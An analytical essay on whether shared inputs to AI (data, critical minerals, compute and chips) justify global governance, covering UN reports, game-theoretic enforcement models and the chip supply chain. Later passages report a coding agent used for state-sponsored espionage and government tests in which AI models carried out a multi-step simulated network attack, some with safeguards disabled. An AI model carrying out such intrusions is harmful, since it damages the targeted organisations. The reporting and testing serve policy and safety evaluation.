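# Shared inputs and global AI governance: whether data, materials and compute give grounds for international cooperation

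## The claim, and what AI is made from

Global governance of artificial intelligence (AI) is the effort by states, companies and international bodies to agree on how people should build and use AI across borders. Advocates give several reasons for it, one of which concerns inputs, meaning anything a developer needs to build or run an AI system. The inputs at issue are data, materials such as minerals, and compute, which means computing power and the chips and data centres that supply it. These inputs come from many countries, and advocates argue that the supplying countries therefore share an interest in the rules for AI and have some claim to a say in them.

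The best-known statement of this reason comes from the United Nations. In October 2023 Secretary-General António Guterres convened a High-level Advisory Body of experts, who served in a personal capacity. They held 18 expert "deep dives", received more than 250 written submissions and published their final report in September 2024. In *Governing AI for Humanity* (2024), the UN High-level Advisory Body on AI called the imperative of global governance "irrefutable". It gave these grounds, in this order:

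1. "AI's raw materials, from critical minerals to training data, are globally sourced."
2. Companies deploy general-purpose AI across borders, and people all over the world find applications for it.
3. The accelerating development of AI concentrates power and wealth on a global scale.
4. Nobody understands the inner workings of AI well enough to control its outputs fully or to predict how it will evolve.
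5. Decision makers do not have to answer for developing, deploying or using systems that they do not understand.
6. The harmful side effects of their decisions are likely to be global as well.

The Advisory Body also argued that because national rules stop at the border, no single country can deal with harms that cross it, or with the long supply chains of computing equipment, training data and energy behind an AI system.

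The argument from inputs is only part of the case for global governance. A reader could reject that argument and still favour global governance because of the side effects. The Advisory Body gives inputs one sentence, with no figures and no explanation of how their origin bears on who should make the rules. Anyone who wants to test the argument has to reconstruct that reasoning. "Irrefutable" is a strong word for this argument, especially in a document that records a majority consensus and expects no member to endorse every point.

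### Training, running and the inputs

An AI model is a very large mathematical function. Its behaviour depends on adjustable numbers called parameters, of which a large language model has billions or more. Training sets these parameters. A program feeds the model text, and the model assigns probabilities to the next token, a unit usually somewhat smaller than a word. The program compares the prediction with the actual next token, calculates how each parameter contributed to the error, and shifts each one slightly in the direction that would have reduced it. It repeats this over trillions of tokens. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026), a group of experts that the UN General Assembly established in 2025, describes the principle as remarkably simple. Training works because language is full of regularities, from grammar to patterns of reasoning.

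Developers then train the model further, on examples of good answers and on tasks whose results a program can check. Running the finished model is called inference. During inference, the parameters stay fixed and the model produces its answer one token at a time.

Engineers count the work in FLOP, single arithmetic operations such as one multiplication or one addition. A common rule of thumb for training a language model is

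C ≈ 6 × N × D

where C is the total in FLOP, N the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. Making a prediction takes about two operations per parameter for each token, and working out the corrections takes about four more. Suppose a model has 100 billion parameters and trains on 10 trillion tokens. The total is 6 × 10¹¹ × 10¹³, or 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP. A single chip that performs 10¹⁵ operations a second would need about 190 years. Ten thousand of them in parallel would need a week at full speed, and in practice two or three times as long, since chips spend much of their time waiting for data.

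Inference needs only the two operations per parameter, so a thousand-token answer from the same model takes 2 × 10¹⁴ FLOP, which one chip can do in a fifth of a second. By the Panel's count, more than a billion people now use conversational AI every week, and thirty such answers for each of a billion people would take as much compute as the training run. A country that has finished training a model therefore still needs chips to run it.

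Those chips are the visible part of compute. An AI chip, or accelerator, is a processor built for the arithmetic just described. The best-known type is the data-centre graphics processing unit (GPU). Developers link thousands of these chips in data centres, which use electricity to run and cool them. The Panel says that a "double shortage" of energy and high-quality data slows progress. But a data centre usually gets its power from a nearby grid or power plant, so energy matters to the argument mostly because compute requires it.

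Training data is whatever the model learns from. For a language model, this is mainly text and code that people wrote for other purposes, plus examples that paid workers have labelled or corrected. According to the Panel, developers are turning to synthetic data, which other models generate, and to automated feedback as good labelled data runs short. Unlike the other inputs, data is not used up when a model is trained on it. The same book can train any number of models at once, in any country, while a chip in use in one data centre is unavailable to every other.

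AI chips depend on critical minerals, which are minerals that a government considers essential and whose supply it fears may fail. *AI Governance and the Geopolitics of Extraction*, from the Centre for International Governance Innovation, a Canadian think tank, attributes that risk to geological scarcity or concentrated production, and its examples include silicon, lithium and cobalt. For advanced AI chips, FP Analytics (2025), the research arm of the magazine *Foreign Policy*, lists gallium, germanium, indium, palladium, tantalum and silicon. Silicon forms the wafer on which manufacturers build the circuits, tantalum goes into capacitors and chip wiring, and indium and germanium go into the optical parts that carry signals between machines. The International Energy Agency's *Supply concentration, export restrictions and declining investment* stresses how much economic value depends on relatively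 small volumes of such minerals.

Policy and research on AI tend to overlook minerals. They focus on chips, databases and clouds, a tendency the Institute for Advanced Study's *Critical Minerals Workshop Summary Report* criticizes, while other scholars study mining separately. The Advisory Body was unusual in putting minerals in the first sentence of its case.

### From talks to inspectors

How much people commit to by accepting the claim depends on what "global governance" means. The Advisory Body arranged the possible functions on a scale of institutional hardness. At the soft end, scientists track emerging developments and establish what they agree on. The next functions are making national approaches compatible and setting common standards for safety and risk. Further up, states support cross-border testing, work together on data, compute and talent, and submit reports for peer review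 by other states. At the hard end, where a binding treaty with inspectors would fall, states set norms and hold one another to them.

The usual model for inspectors is the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). States shared the peaceful benefits of nuclear energy in exchange for guarantees that it would not be used to make more weapons. The UN High-level Advisory Body on AI thought the comparison was limited. Nuclear energy involves well-defined processes and specific materials, many of which states control. Nuclear weapons are also expensive to build and difficult to hide, and the Advisory Body expected AI weapons to be neither. It also pointed to bodies such as the Financial Action Task Force, which works on financial risk without a treaty.

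It concluded that the case for an agency with powers of monitoring, verification and enforcement "has not been made thus far", and that governments showed little appetite for an expensive new organisation. It also called global governance of every aspect of AI "impossible and undesirable", given how far states' interests diverge. Anyone who cites the "irrefutable" imperative in support of inspections is therefore going beyond what it concluded.

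They did accept that states might have to consider a stronger institution if risks became more serious and more concentrated. Possible triggers included the prospect of uncontrollable systems or signs of "superintelligence". In July 2026 the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI reported that reliable methods for keeping control of highly autonomous AI systems are lacking. That finding is relevant to the first trigger, but the Panel has no mandate to prescribe policy and did not call for an agency.

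### Who takes part, and what the Advisory Body proposed

The Advisory Body's main complaint about existing governance was that most of the world has no part in it. Its members took seven AI initiatives from outside the UN, dating from 2019 to 2024:

- the AI principles of the OECD, a club of mostly rich economies
- the AI principles of the G20
- a ministerial declaration of the Global Partnership on AI
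- the group that drafted the Council of Europe's AI convention
- a statement by G7 ministers
- the declaration from the AI summit at Bletchley Park
- the ministerial statement from the AI summit in Seoul

Seven countries had joined every initiative, 68 had joined some, and 118 had joined none. In the UN's African Group, 48 of 54 states had joined none, while all 29 states in the Western European and Others Group had joined at least one.

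These figures depend partly on which initiatives were sampled. The seven countries with a full score are the G7 members: Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, the United Kingdom and the United States. Since the sample includes a G7 statement, no other country could have scored seven. The figure of 118 is more reliable, because removing an initiative from the list could not lower it. But the sample leaves out UNESCO's 2021 Recommendation on the Ethics of AI and two 2024 resolutions of the UN General Assembly, where the 118 countries also had a vote. One of those resolutions passed unanimously.

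To fill the gaps the Advisory Body made seven recommendations. Set against the inputs, they look like this:

| Recommendation | What it would do | Input concerned |
|---|---|---|
| 1. International scientific panel | Report yearly on capabilities, opportunities and risks | None directly |
| 2. Policy dialogue | Bring governments and others together twice a year | None directly |
| 3. AI standards exchange | Keep a register of definitions and standards, and find gaps | None directly |
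| 4. Capacity development network | Link training centres that offer expertise, compute and data | Access to compute and data |
| 5. Global fund for AI | Pay for shared computing, data sets and testing tools | Access to compute and data |
| 6. Global AI data framework | Set principles for training data and ways to exchange it | Data |
| 7. AI office in the UN Secretariat | Support the other six and advise the Secretary-General | None directly |

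Only the data framework would govern an input itself. It would set common standards for where training data comes from and how developers use it, and it would promote data trusts, in which trustees control access on terms that the owners set. But the Advisory Body had model contracts in mind more than binding law, and the framework would create no new rights over data.

The capacity network and the fund would help countries that lack compute to obtain some. The ambition is limited here too, because the Advisory Body thought it unrealistic to promise compute that even the wealthiest countries and companies struggle to acquire.

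No recommendation deals with mining, refining or trading minerals, or proposes tracking where AI chips are. The Advisory Body lists excessive use of rare minerals among the environmental risks and mentions the supply chains of computing equipment, but proposes no measure for either. This may be partly because its members confined themselves to what the UN could realistically achieve within a year. Still, the omission suggests that the sentence about raw materials was meant much more to show how international AI is than to identify something for states to regulate together.

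### The Panel and the Geneva Dialogue

Member states acted on the first two recommendations in 2025, when the General Assembly established the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI and a Global Dialogue on AI Governance. The Panel has 40 members, and its co-chairs are the Canadian computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and the Filipino journalist Maria Ressa. It released its preliminary report on 1 July 2026.

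The Advisory Body wrote that raw materials come from all over the world, but the Panel emphasises that the main inputs, which it lists as computing power, data and engineering talent, are concentrated in a few firms in a few countries. In 2025 the United States held 75% of the computing power in the 500 largest known AI clusters, China 15% and all other countries 10%. At several steps in the supply chain for advanced AI, one provider has at least 80% of the world market. People speak more than 7,000 languages, but developers train and optimise their models for only a small fraction of them. The Panel does not list minerals among the main inputs. It mentions them under environmental effects, where it calls the geopolitics of their supply chains "underexamined".

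Ore, text and labour can come from dozens of countries while a few companies decide what happens to them. Wide sourcing and narrow control are separate facts, however, and the Panel offers much more evidence for narrow control. Its report also does not independently support the UN as the place for governance, because the Panel starts from the premise that the UN is the foremost forum for risks of this scale, citing *Governing AI for Humanity*. *UN Scientific Panel Warns of AI Concentration But UN's Vision Entrenches It*, a critique in Tech Policy Press, points to a deeper tension between the Panel's warning and the UN's own vision.

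The first Global Dialogue met in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026. eTrade for all's *Global Dialogue on AI Governance* lists its four themes as the opportunities and implications of AI, the divides in capacity and access, safe and trustworthy AI, and human rights. Xinhua's *Global conference calls for building inclusive, beneficial AI governance system* (2026) reported that Guterres called at the opening for a global governance mechanism and for access for the billions of people AI has left out. Delegations came from 163 countries, far more than had joined any of the seven earlier initiatives, but the United States, where most of the compute is, rejects the UN's approach.

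The co-chairs later published a summary of the discussions. According to CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs' Summary finally published*, it records calls for more investment in computing power, data, skills and institutions, and for helping developing countries to build and shape AI as well as use it. These requests for a larger share of the inputs are at the soft end of the Advisory Body's scale. The second Dialogue will take place in New York in May 2027, after the Panel's next annual report, according to the UN's page for the Panel's *Preliminary Report*.

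## The argument from shared inputs to shared rules

The delegations in Geneva asked for a larger share of data, computing power and skills. Wanting more of an input does not by itself give a country a reason to make rules together with whoever supplies it. The Advisory Body's argument needs such a reason, and written out in steps it has to run roughly as follows:

1. Nobody can build or run advanced AI without data, materials and compute.
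2. These inputs come from many countries.
3. When the inputs to a technology come from many countries, those countries should make the rules for it together.
4. Therefore countries should make the rules for AI together.

Few people would dispute premises 1 and 2, so the argument's success depends on premise 3, which the Advisory Body left out. Advocates can defend premise 3 on grounds of necessity, leverage or fairness, and each defence produces a different argument.

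The defence from necessity assumes that a state can govern a technology only if it has authority over the technology's inputs. Every state depends on AI inputs under another state's authority, so no state can govern AI alone. The UN High-level Advisory Body on AI came closest to this argument when it called AI "transboundary in structure and application" and concluded that AI needs a global approach. Its members also expected the "illusion" that any one state or group of states could control AI to fade as the technology spreads.

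The leverage argument is that whoever controls an input that others cannot replace can enforce the rules by withholding it from a state that breaks them. Most international agreements lack such a sanction, so an agreement on AI might hold where others have failed.

According to the fairness version of the argument, people who contribute to a product deserve a say in how others use it. Countries that supply minerals, text or labour for AI would then deserve a say in the rules for AI.

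These conclusions differ in strength. Necessity, if it holds, gives even the most powerful state a reason to cooperate. Leverage only offers a way to enforce an agreement that states already want. Fairness bears on who should take part, and it would apply even if a few powerful states could manage AI competently on their own.

### Two meanings of "shared"

An input can be called "shared" because it comes from many countries, as text does, or because many countries depend on the few that control it. The machines that print the finest chip circuits are shared in the second sense, since one Dutch company supplies them to every leading chipmaker.

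| Version | What it assumes | Sense of "shared" it needs | What it would establish |
|---|---|---|---|
| Necessity | A state must control a technology's inputs to govern it | Either, as long as some inputs lie abroad | No state can govern AI alone |
| Leverage | Suppliers can withhold something that others cannot replace | Held by a few | Suppliers can enforce an agreement |
| Fairness | Contributors deserve a say | Spread over many countries | Supplier countries should take part |

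A country has less leverage over others when they can get an input from many sources. Edward Fishman argues in *Foreign Affairs* that a country controls a chokepoint only if it has a near monopoly, not just the largest market share. The dollar meets this test because it is on one side of nearly 90% of foreign exchange transactions. So do AI chips from the American company Nvidia and China's refining of rare earths, each with a market share of roughly 85 to 90%. A country that mines a tenth of the world's supply of a metal has no comparable power, because its customers can buy elsewhere.

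Narrow control causes a different problem for the argument, because the few countries that control the important inputs may be enough to settle the rules. Woodward and Rogoyski (2026) say in *Sovereign by necessity?* that two countries control about 90% of frontier computing power, which matches the UN Panel's figures for the United States and China. Roberts, Hine and colleagues (2024) suggest in *Global AI governance* that, with this kind of concentration, an agreement between China, the European Union and the United States may be sufficient to mitigate the key risks, questions of legitimacy aside. They did not think such an agreement was close. The EU favoured new regulation, the United States a lighter touch, and China a mixture of industry self-discipline and targeted laws.

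Advocates use "shared" in two different senses if they cite the wide sourcing of inputs to show that every country is involved, then cite narrow control over those inputs to show that the rules could be enforced. They can avoid this only by treating each input, and each stage of its production, separately. For example, a dozen countries may mine a metal while one country refines nearly all of it.

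### Cars, coffee and uranium

Premise 3 is a general claim about technologies, so it should hold for products other than AI. A modern car contains parts from dozens of countries, yet no world regulator decides how people build or drive cars. A UN forum in Geneva harmonises technical standards for vehicles, but each government chooses which standards to adopt and enforces them itself. A government doesn't need authority over foreign steel or wiring to enforce its standards, because it controls its own market and can keep a car with bad brakes off the road.

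Coffee looks more promising for the argument, since it grows in the tropics and people drink most of it elsewhere. Producing and consuming countries signed agreements that set coffee export quotas for much of the period from the 1960s to 1989. But the quotas were meant to keep up the price producers received. They did not govern what anyone did with the coffee, and they collapsed when the members could no longer agree on them.

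Uranium is much closer to being regulated worldwide. Nearly every state has accepted some form of international inspection of its nuclear material, because enriched uranium can be used in a bomb. The Non-Proliferation Treaty, the 1968 agreement against the spread of nuclear weapons, requires members without such weapons to accept inspections wherever their uranium comes from, even if they mine, enrich and use all of it at home.

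Wide sourcing is therefore neither sufficient for world regulation, as cars and coffee show, nor necessary, as home-mined uranium shows. Uranium does show that an input can be a good place to apply a rule that exists for another reason. A nuclear bomb needs a particular material that few facilities can produce, so inspectors monitor the material and the facilities. If AI resembles uranium in this respect, states could govern it through its inputs, but the reason to govern it would still be what it can do.

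The car example also shows why the necessity version is weak. A state can regulate what companies sell and use on its territory without controlling the inputs or waiting for the countries that supply them. The EU makes very few of the AI chips its companies use, yet it has a binding AI Act. *Envisioning a Global Regime Complex to Govern Artificial Intelligence* (2024), published by the Carnegie Endowment, a Washington think tank, describes that law alongside China's binding rules on chatbots, which have been in force since August 2023.

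A state acting alone cannot decide how another country's mines, data-labelling firms or chip factories operate, so the necessity version of the argument is right on this point. But it supports agreements about supply chains, which ordinary trade and labour treaties could contain, and gives little support to common rules for AI systems.

Dependence on foreign inputs can also lead a state to conclude that it should produce them at home instead. Woodward and Rogoyski examined this option for states that host no leading AI developer and found it only partly feasible. Such a state can run models on its own hardware and keep control of its data, but most cannot train models at the leaders' pace, because the cost of keeping up multiplies by 2 to 3.5 every year. Among other things, Woodward and Rogoyski advise these states to pool capability within a region and negotiate guaranteed access with the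 states that produce the models. These would be international agreements, but they would deal much more with who gets the technology than with how anyone may use it.

### Harm that crosses borders

Aviation does have worldwide rules, and Rebecca Finlay (2026) presents them as a model for AI in *AI Will Affect Everyone's Future. Its Governance Can't Belong to a Few*. Finlay heads the Partnership on AI, an organisation that brings companies and civil society together. In 1944 governments founded the International Civil Aviation Organization, which replaced a patchwork of national rules with a single framework and contributed to a sharp fall in accident rates. Aircraft need common rules because they fly between countries, regardless of where their parts are made.

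By the same test, the reason for common rules on AI is harm that crosses borders, not shared inputs. If a country built AI entirely from its own ore, chips and texts, and its systems could break into foreign computers, its neighbours would have as much reason to want common rules as they have today. If AI were made from the inputs of a hundred countries but its effects never left the country where it ran, foreigners would have little reason to regulate it, apart from whatever they might claim as suppliers.

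This kind of harm has already happened. In November 2025 the American developer Anthropic disclosed that a group, which it identified with high confidence as Chinese state-sponsored, had used its coding agent for espionage against roughly thirty organisations. Woodward and Rogoyski describe the campaign as the first publicly reported case of a largely autonomous cyberattack at scale outside a laboratory. The AI did an estimated 80 to 90% of the tactical work, and a small number of the intrusions succeeded. The campaign did not depend on where Anthropic's chips or training data came from.

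Control of the inputs also does little to contain a model after its release. The Carnegie Endowment observed that although a handful of countries develop advanced AI, governments cannot easily keep access to many models within borders. This is clearest with open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download. In July 2026, the Chinese developer Moonshot AI announced an open-weight model called Kimi K3. British and American government institutes tested it on a 32-step attack on a simulated corporate network, which would take a human expert about twenty hours. Kimi K3 completed the attack in one of ten attempts, and its own safeguards did not stop it from trying. The strongest closed models, with their system-level safeguards switched off for the test, succeeded six or seven times in ten. A state cannot protect itself from such attacks by regulating its own developers.

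Cross-border harm is also a limited ground for global rules. The attacks so far have exploited familiar weaknesses, such as unpatched software and default passwords, which organisations can fix themselves. Woodward and Rogoyski attribute a substantial share of the near-term risk to how organisations deploy and contain capable models, and they think any organisation can practise containment on its own systems. A country can therefore reduce much of its exposure without a treaty. The rest depends on other countries' restraint, and the UN High-level Advisory Body on AI warned that, under competition, governments and companies "might be tempted to cut corners".

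The fairness version faces the same rival argument. The Advisory Body's appeal to equity concerns decisions about technology "that affects us", and Finlay likewise grounds wider participation on AI's effects on everyone's lives. Both base the claim to a say on being affected, which gives a claim to different countries than supplying inputs would. A small island state with no mines and little text online contributes almost nothing to AI and may be as exposed to it as anyone. A supplier's claim might also be met by a fair price, just as a coffee grower who gets a good price has no further right to set the rules for cafés. An advocate needs some further reason why suppliers should help govern AI, for instance that developers took people's writing without asking or paying them.

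### Interdependence as restraint and as a weapon

The argument from leverage holds up better against these comparisons, because inputs are only a means in it. Whether leverage works depends on how mutual dependence affects states, which political scientists have long disputed.

Robert Keohane and Joseph Nye gave the classic account of interdependence in *Power and Interdependence* (1977). Two states are interdependent when each would be harmed if exchange between them stopped. They distinguished sensitivity, what a state loses before it has had time to adjust, from vulnerability, what it still loses afterwards. A country that can find another supplier within a month is sensitive to a cut-off but hardly vulnerable. The less vulnerable side has more bargaining power.

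They accepted, as a first approximation, that the United States looked like a hub in the world's networks. But they thought other hubs were possible, and they expected the imbalance of power to shrink as other countries filled the gaps. Nye later argued that entanglement between economies can restrain cyberattacks, because the attacker would also harm itself. On this view, trade in AI inputs already gives states a reason to be careful with one another.

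In *Weaponized Interdependence*, Farrell and Newman (2019) argued that global networks tend to grow more lopsided over time, until most traffic passes through a few hubs and no single participant gains by leaving. This happens because newcomers prefer to connect to whoever already has many connections, and because a service becomes more useful as more people use it. Their main example is SWIFT, the system banks use to send one another payment instructions. It grew from about 500 firms in 22 countries in 1977 to some 11,000 institutions in more than 200 countries by 2016, when a bank outside it could hardly work internationally.

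A state with authority over a network hub can use it as a weapon in two ways, even if, like SWIFT, the hub was not designed as one. It can watch what passes through, which Farrell and Newman call the panopticon effect, and it can shut others out, which they call the chokepoint effect. Drezner (2020), in *The Uses and Abuses of Weaponized Interdependence*, describes the result as "a bargaining advantage over others" that an actor draws from its position in a network. To gain this advantage, the state needs jurisdiction over the hub, as well as laws and agencies that can make the hub's owners obey. The United States had both in finance, with the help of its allies. On the internet, it could collect information on a vast scale but had no institutions that could oblige American companies to cut other countries off.

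Farrell and Newman also note that their theory does not apply to markets with many suppliers and no central infrastructure, such as oil, because no state holds a single point of control. This limit agrees with Fishman's test and rules out leverage from most widely sourced inputs. Where leverage exists, nothing ties it to rules that states have agreed on. "Focal points of cooperation have become sites of control," Farrell and Newman write, and an international body that pooled chips or data could also become a site of control.

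So far the trade in compute has followed their account more closely than Keohane and Nye's. In June 2026 the US Department of Commerce ordered Anthropic to obtain licences before providing its two most advanced models to any foreign person anywhere. The company could not quickly tell foreign users from domestic ones, so it disabled the models for everyone. Allied governments had broken no agreement, but Woodward and Rogoyski report that businesses and government users in their countries lost access without warning.

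### What a cut-off does to an agreement

The repeated prisoner's dilemma, a standard model from game theory, shows when such power can help states keep an agreement. Suppose two states promise to follow a safety rule that slows AI development. In each round, each state either keeps the rule or breaks it. If both keep it, each gets 3 points (R, the reward). If one breaks it while the other keeps it, the breaker gets 5 (T, the temptation) and the other gets 0. If both break it, each gets 1 (P, the punishment).

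In a single round, breaking the rule pays better whatever the other side does, since 5 is more than 3 and 1 is more than 0. Both break it and end up with 1 each, although they could have had 3. Repetition can change this. Let δ be the weight that a state gives to the next round compared with the present one, between 0 and 1. Suppose also that each state keeps the rule until the other breaks it, and breaks it in every round after that. A state then compares two totals:

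Keep the rule: R + δR + δ²R + … = R / (1 − δ)

Break it now: T + δP + δ²P + … = T + δP / (1 − δ)

Keeping the rule is at least as good when

δ ≥ (T − R) / (T − P) = (5 − 3) / (5 − 1) = 0.5

So cooperation can last if both states value the next round at least half as much as the present one.

Now suppose that if a state breaks the rule, the other side also cuts off an input, such as chips, and the breaker loses 1.5 points in each later round. Its punishment payoff falls from 1 to −0.5, and the bar falls to 2 / 5.5, or about 0.36. For a state with δ = 0.4, keeping the rule is worth 5 points in total. Breaking it would bring 5.67 points without the cut-off but 4.67 with it, so the threat keeps this state in the agreement. The payoffs are invented, so they show the direction of the effect but not its size.

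The result depends on the threat being credible. A buyer may reasonably doubt that a supplier will stop selling chips, because the supplier would lose the revenue. The supplier must also cut off sales only in response to a breach. If a state expects to lose its supply whatever it does, it loses 1.5 points from every payoff, and the bar returns to (3.5 − 1.5) / (3.5 + 0.5) = 0.5. The state is then worse off, and the threat no longer helps the agreement. The order of June 2026 was closer to this case, because foreign governments could not have avoided it by keeping a rule.

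The Secure Chips Agreement, proposed in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025), does meet the condition. Its members would restrict exports of large quantities of the most advanced AI chips to any state that had not been found to comply with the safeguards of a new international agency. A state that later complied could have its case reassessed.

Someone must also notice the breach. If a state can break the rule for two rounds before the other side finds out, the threshold without a cut-off rises from 0.5 to 0.71. A cut-off lowers it to 0.60, which is still above the 0.5 for prompt detection without a cut-off. On these numbers, detecting breaches quickly helps more than controlling the chips.

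### One-sided dependence

In the calculation so far, each state could cut off the other. Suppose instead that state A makes the chips and state B buys them. B's threshold is the lower one, 0.36, but A's is still 0.5 because B has nothing to withhold. If both have a δ of 0.4, B would be willing to keep the rule, but A would break it. B can foresee this, so it has no reason to keep the rule either, and the agreement fails.

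A can also use its position to demand that B follow the rule while A ignores it, and threaten to stop the chips if B refuses. B gets 0 in every round if it obeys. If it refuses, it gets 1 in that round and −0.5 in every round after. Obeying is the better choice whenever δ is at least two-thirds. States that patient could have kept the original agreement without any threat, at 3 points each, but A now gets 5 in every round and has no reason to return to it. One-sided leverage can therefore sustain a rule that B had no part in making.

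When two states depend on each other for inputs, the bar for cooperation is lower for both. The United States and China come closest to this, since the United States controls advanced chips and China controls refined minerals. But the model leaves out the damage to trust when a state uses this leverage. Roberts and colleagues report that at the UN Security Council's first meeting on AI, in July 2023, a Chinese delegate said US export controls were undermining the prospects for cooperation. States have no higher authority to enforce a bargain and must guess at one another's intentions, so a cut-off meant as enforcement can easily look like an attempt to win the AI race.

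A state that fears being cut off can also build its own supply. Before the First World War, Britain dominated the world's submarine telegraph cables, and Germany responded by trying to develop wireless. Farrell and Newman found that the United States' 2018 decision to exclude the Chinese firm ZTE from global supply chains appears to have led Beijing to reconsider its reliance on foreign chipmakers. In Keohane and Nye's terms, such a state is trying to turn vulnerability into mere sensitivity.

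In the model, how much this matters depends on how soon B can replace the lost chips. If B needs two rounds after a breach, its bar is 0.38, only slightly above the 0.36 of a permanent cut-off. If it needs one round, the bar is 0.41. The bar returns to 0.5 only if B has the replacement ready before it breaks the rule. A supplier therefore has less to fear from a state that starts building factories after a breach than from one that builds them while still following the rule.

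*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty with commentary, takes account of this danger. It would let only members buy AI chips and the equipment for making them, which gives countries a reason to join. Chip sales to members would have a presumption of approval, but equipment sales would not, because a factory can make chips for many years and a country might join, build its own supply chain and then withdraw. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) considers a related scheme, in which exports of AI chips to listed countries would in effect need a licence from an international authority. This scheme also appears difficult to protect against a member that later decides to break the agreement. Withholding the equipment delays this problem, but it also keeps members dependent on their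 suppliers, which gives them a reason to build their own factories.

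## The chip supply chain and who controls each step

Withholding AI chips puts pressure on a buyer only while the buyer cannot get them elsewhere or make its own. Finding or building an alternative is harder at some steps of the supply chain than at others, because some steps have a single supplier and others have many. The B300, a data-centre GPU that Nvidia sells for roughly $40,000, is typical. Engineers in California design it, a Taiwanese company makes it with Dutch machines, and most of the type of memory it needs comes from South Korea.

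### From design to data centre

Nvidia designs chips, and other companies manufacture them. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) puts Nvidia's share of the market for data-centre GPUs at more than 90%. That figure excludes the chips Google and Amazon design for their own data centres. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI hardware, assumes that Nvidia will take 52% of the world's high-bandwidth memory in 2026 and 44% in 2027. Nearly all of this memory goes into AI chips, so other designers must be taking much of the rest. Buyers therefore have some choice of designer, although most of the alternatives are American too.

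Nvidia's software ties customers to the company more firmly than its hardware does. Programmers use Nvidia's chips through a platform called CUDA. They have to adapt code written for CUDA before it runs well on other chips, and the adapted code is often somewhat slower.

To make a chip, a factory (a "fab") projects patterns of light onto a silicon wafer, layer by layer. The finest patterns need extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light, which has about a fourteenth of the wavelength used in older machines. An EUV machine produces this light by firing a laser at droplets of molten tin, tens of thousands of times a second. Air and glass absorb the light, so the machine works in a vacuum and uses mirrors instead of lenses. The Dutch company ASML is the only manufacturer of EUV machines. Sastry and colleagues note that the technology took several decades and billions of dollars to develop. ASML also depends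 on other countries, since it buys its mirrors from Zeiss in Germany and develops its light sources in California.

TSMC, in Taiwan, operates most of these machines. It is a foundry, a company that makes chips to other companies' designs. It held 72.5% of the whole foundry market in the second quarter, according to Focus Taiwan's *TSMC's market share hits record 72.5% in Q2* (2026). Evertiq's *SMIC narrows gap with Samsung as global foundry revenue hits record* (2026) gives South Korea's Samsung 5.9% and SMIC, the largest Chinese foundry, 5.4%. These shares include cheap chips for cars and household appliances, so they overstate SMIC's strength in AI and understate TSMC's. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) reports that TSMC makes almost all advanced logic chips, the kind that process data rather than store it.

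A rival with the same machines would still struggle to match TSMC. An advanced chip goes through hundreds of processing steps, and a speck of dust at any of them can ruin it. If defects fall on the wafer at random, the proportion of chips that work, known as the yield, is

Y = e^(−A × D)

where A is the area of the chip in square centimetres and D the number of defects per square centimetre. Suppose an experienced fab has 0.1 defects per square centimetre and a newcomer 0.3. For a chip of 8 square centimetres, close to the largest that one exposure can print, the experienced fab gets a yield of 45% and the newcomer 9%. The newcomer can do better with smaller chips, and Huawei, China's leading designer of AI chips, seems to have chosen this option. Epoch AI reports that Huawei shrank its dies (single pieces of silicon) from about 665 to 400 square millimetres as it came to rely more on SMIC.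 At 0.3 defects, that would raise the yield from 14% to 30%. The defect rates here are only examples, as fabs keep the real ones secret.

The logic die also needs high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which supplies data fast enough to keep its arithmetic units from standing idle. Manufacturers stack memory dies and place the stack right beside the logic die, with thousands of tiny wires between them. Only three companies make HBM on a large scale. EconoTimes' *Samsung Narrows SK hynix's HBM Revenue Lead as Share Reaches 33%* (2026) puts their rounded shares of HBM revenue in the second quarter of 2026 at 50% for SK Hynix, 33% for Samsung and 18% for the American company Micron. SK Hynix had 58% one quarter earlier. Samsung had probably overtaken it by the third quarter, with HBM revenue of $8.7 billion against $7.6 billion, according to estimates by the investment bank Bernstein reported in 권's *삼성전자,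 3분기 HBM 매출서 SK하이닉스 추월 전망…번스타인 분석* (2026).

No company has a near monopoly here by Fishman's test, because a buyer that SK Hynix turned away could go to Samsung. South Korea comes much closer, since the two companies together have more than four-fifths of the market. The country's share matters more than either company's for an agreement between states, provided the government can make both companies comply.

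The next step is advanced packaging, which joins the logic and the memory into one device. No machine can print a die much larger than 850 square millimetres, so Blackwell chips such as the B300 combine two large dies with eight stacks of HBM. These sit on an interposer, a thin piece of silicon with very dense copper wiring. A fault at this stage can waste all the expensive parts. Koopmanschap and Barten found no alternative to TSMC's packaging at a comparable scale or yield.

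Assembly is much more open to competition. Manufacturers such as Foxconn and Quanta, most of them Taiwanese, build the packaged chips into servers and racks at plants in several countries. Nvidia's standard rack, which connects 72 GPUs so that each can exchange data with any other at full speed, caused manufacturing problems, but several companies now build it. The racks then go into a data centre, which needs land, power and cooling. Any country with enough money and electricity can host one, so a state has little to gain by threatening to withhold this step. Data centres matter to an agreement mainly because they are large and stay in one place.

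### Four properties, tested in 2026

Sastry and colleagues argued that compute is easier to govern than data, algorithms or skilled people because it is detectable, excludable (its owner can keep others from using it) and quantifiable, and has a concentrated supply chain. They rated compute high on all four properties and the other inputs high on none.

Commercial satellite images can help outsiders estimate a data centre's computing capacity. Cottier and Bye (2026), in *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap*, used them to study a group of Huawei data centres at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia. They counted the cooling units, calculated how much heat these could remove, and inferred how much power the computers inside could draw. Colour fringes around the fans and vapour above a cooling tower indicated which buildings were running. They used Huawei's chip sales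 to work out which chips the buildings probably held. They estimated the capacity at 81,000 H100-equivalents, a unit based on the speed of the H100, an Nvidia chip that first shipped in 2022.

An outside group could therefore find and measure a major Chinese site without sending an inspector. But the 90% confidence interval runs from 36,000 to 141,000, and the images don't show which models the chips run. Smaller sites are harder to detect, and Koopmanschap and Barten consider satellites reliable above about 10 megawatts, enough for some 10,000 H100s. They also report that Epoch AI had traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million AI chips to the company that owned them, but had located the buildings for only 15% of the total. Its researchers had looked only for large sites, so a more thorough search would find more. Even so, hundreds of thousands of chips, and perhaps millions, have no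 known owner.

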